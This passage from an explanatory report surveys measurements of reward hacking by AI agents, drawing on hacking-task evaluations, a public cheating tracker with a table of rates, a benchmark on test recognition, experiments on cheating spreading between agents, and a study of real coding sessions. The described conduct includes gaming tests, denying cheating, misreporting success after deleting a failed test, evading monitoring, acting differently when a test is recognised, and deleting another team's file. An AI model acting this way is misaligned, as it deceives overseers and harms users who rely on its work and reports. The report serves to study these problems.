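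Published cases are also an unusual sample, so nobody can work out from them what share of reward errors cause trouble. The word "goblin" is easy to count, and users found it odd. A reward that made answers slightly longer or less careful might never prompt an investigation, and a company would have little reason to write about one that did no visible harm. Zhang had to train with longer test suites as well to show that leaky tests did little harm.

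### How often current models cheat

Evaluators can measure cheating in released models without knowing how developers trained them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested five models on simulated hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five broke the rules and that most would not admit it when asked. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives the detailed figures. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%) and GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%), differences small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat in 9.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models searched for published solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the test software for answers.

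Cheating rates vary much more among newer models. Press reports in December 2026 said that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents cheat far less than their rivals. These reports drew on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. The tracker measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with rates from the same test reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

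| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but there is a definite gap between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to developers. Its definition of cheating includes more than dishonestly raising a score. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

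Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's results, but their cheating rates differ on another benchmark, which is still in development. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on that benchmark. In one environment designed to tempt the model, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single environment, but it suggests that low rates can partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test.

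Other agents' behaviour also affects whether an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 34% of agents that saw a cheat rejected by an AI reviewer.

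The cheating also carried over to new problems. When agents couldn't see any teammates' work, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The agents weren't trained between these conditions, so a high cheating rate isn't by itself evidence of a faulty training reward.

### Cheating in everyday use

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 sessions of real coding work, which avoid the artificial setting of a test. The sessions came from a public data set and from Transluce, the research organisation where she works. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests.

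User complaints are a much weaker source of rates. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 unverified reports from public posts. A language model sorted the reports into categories and labelled 217 (6.0%) as reward hacking. This share of complaints can't be converted into a rate per session, because nobody knows how many sessions went well or how many faults users missed. The reports are more useful for choosing what to investigate. For example, a developer could use the 45 reports of test tampering to decide which training environments to inspect first.
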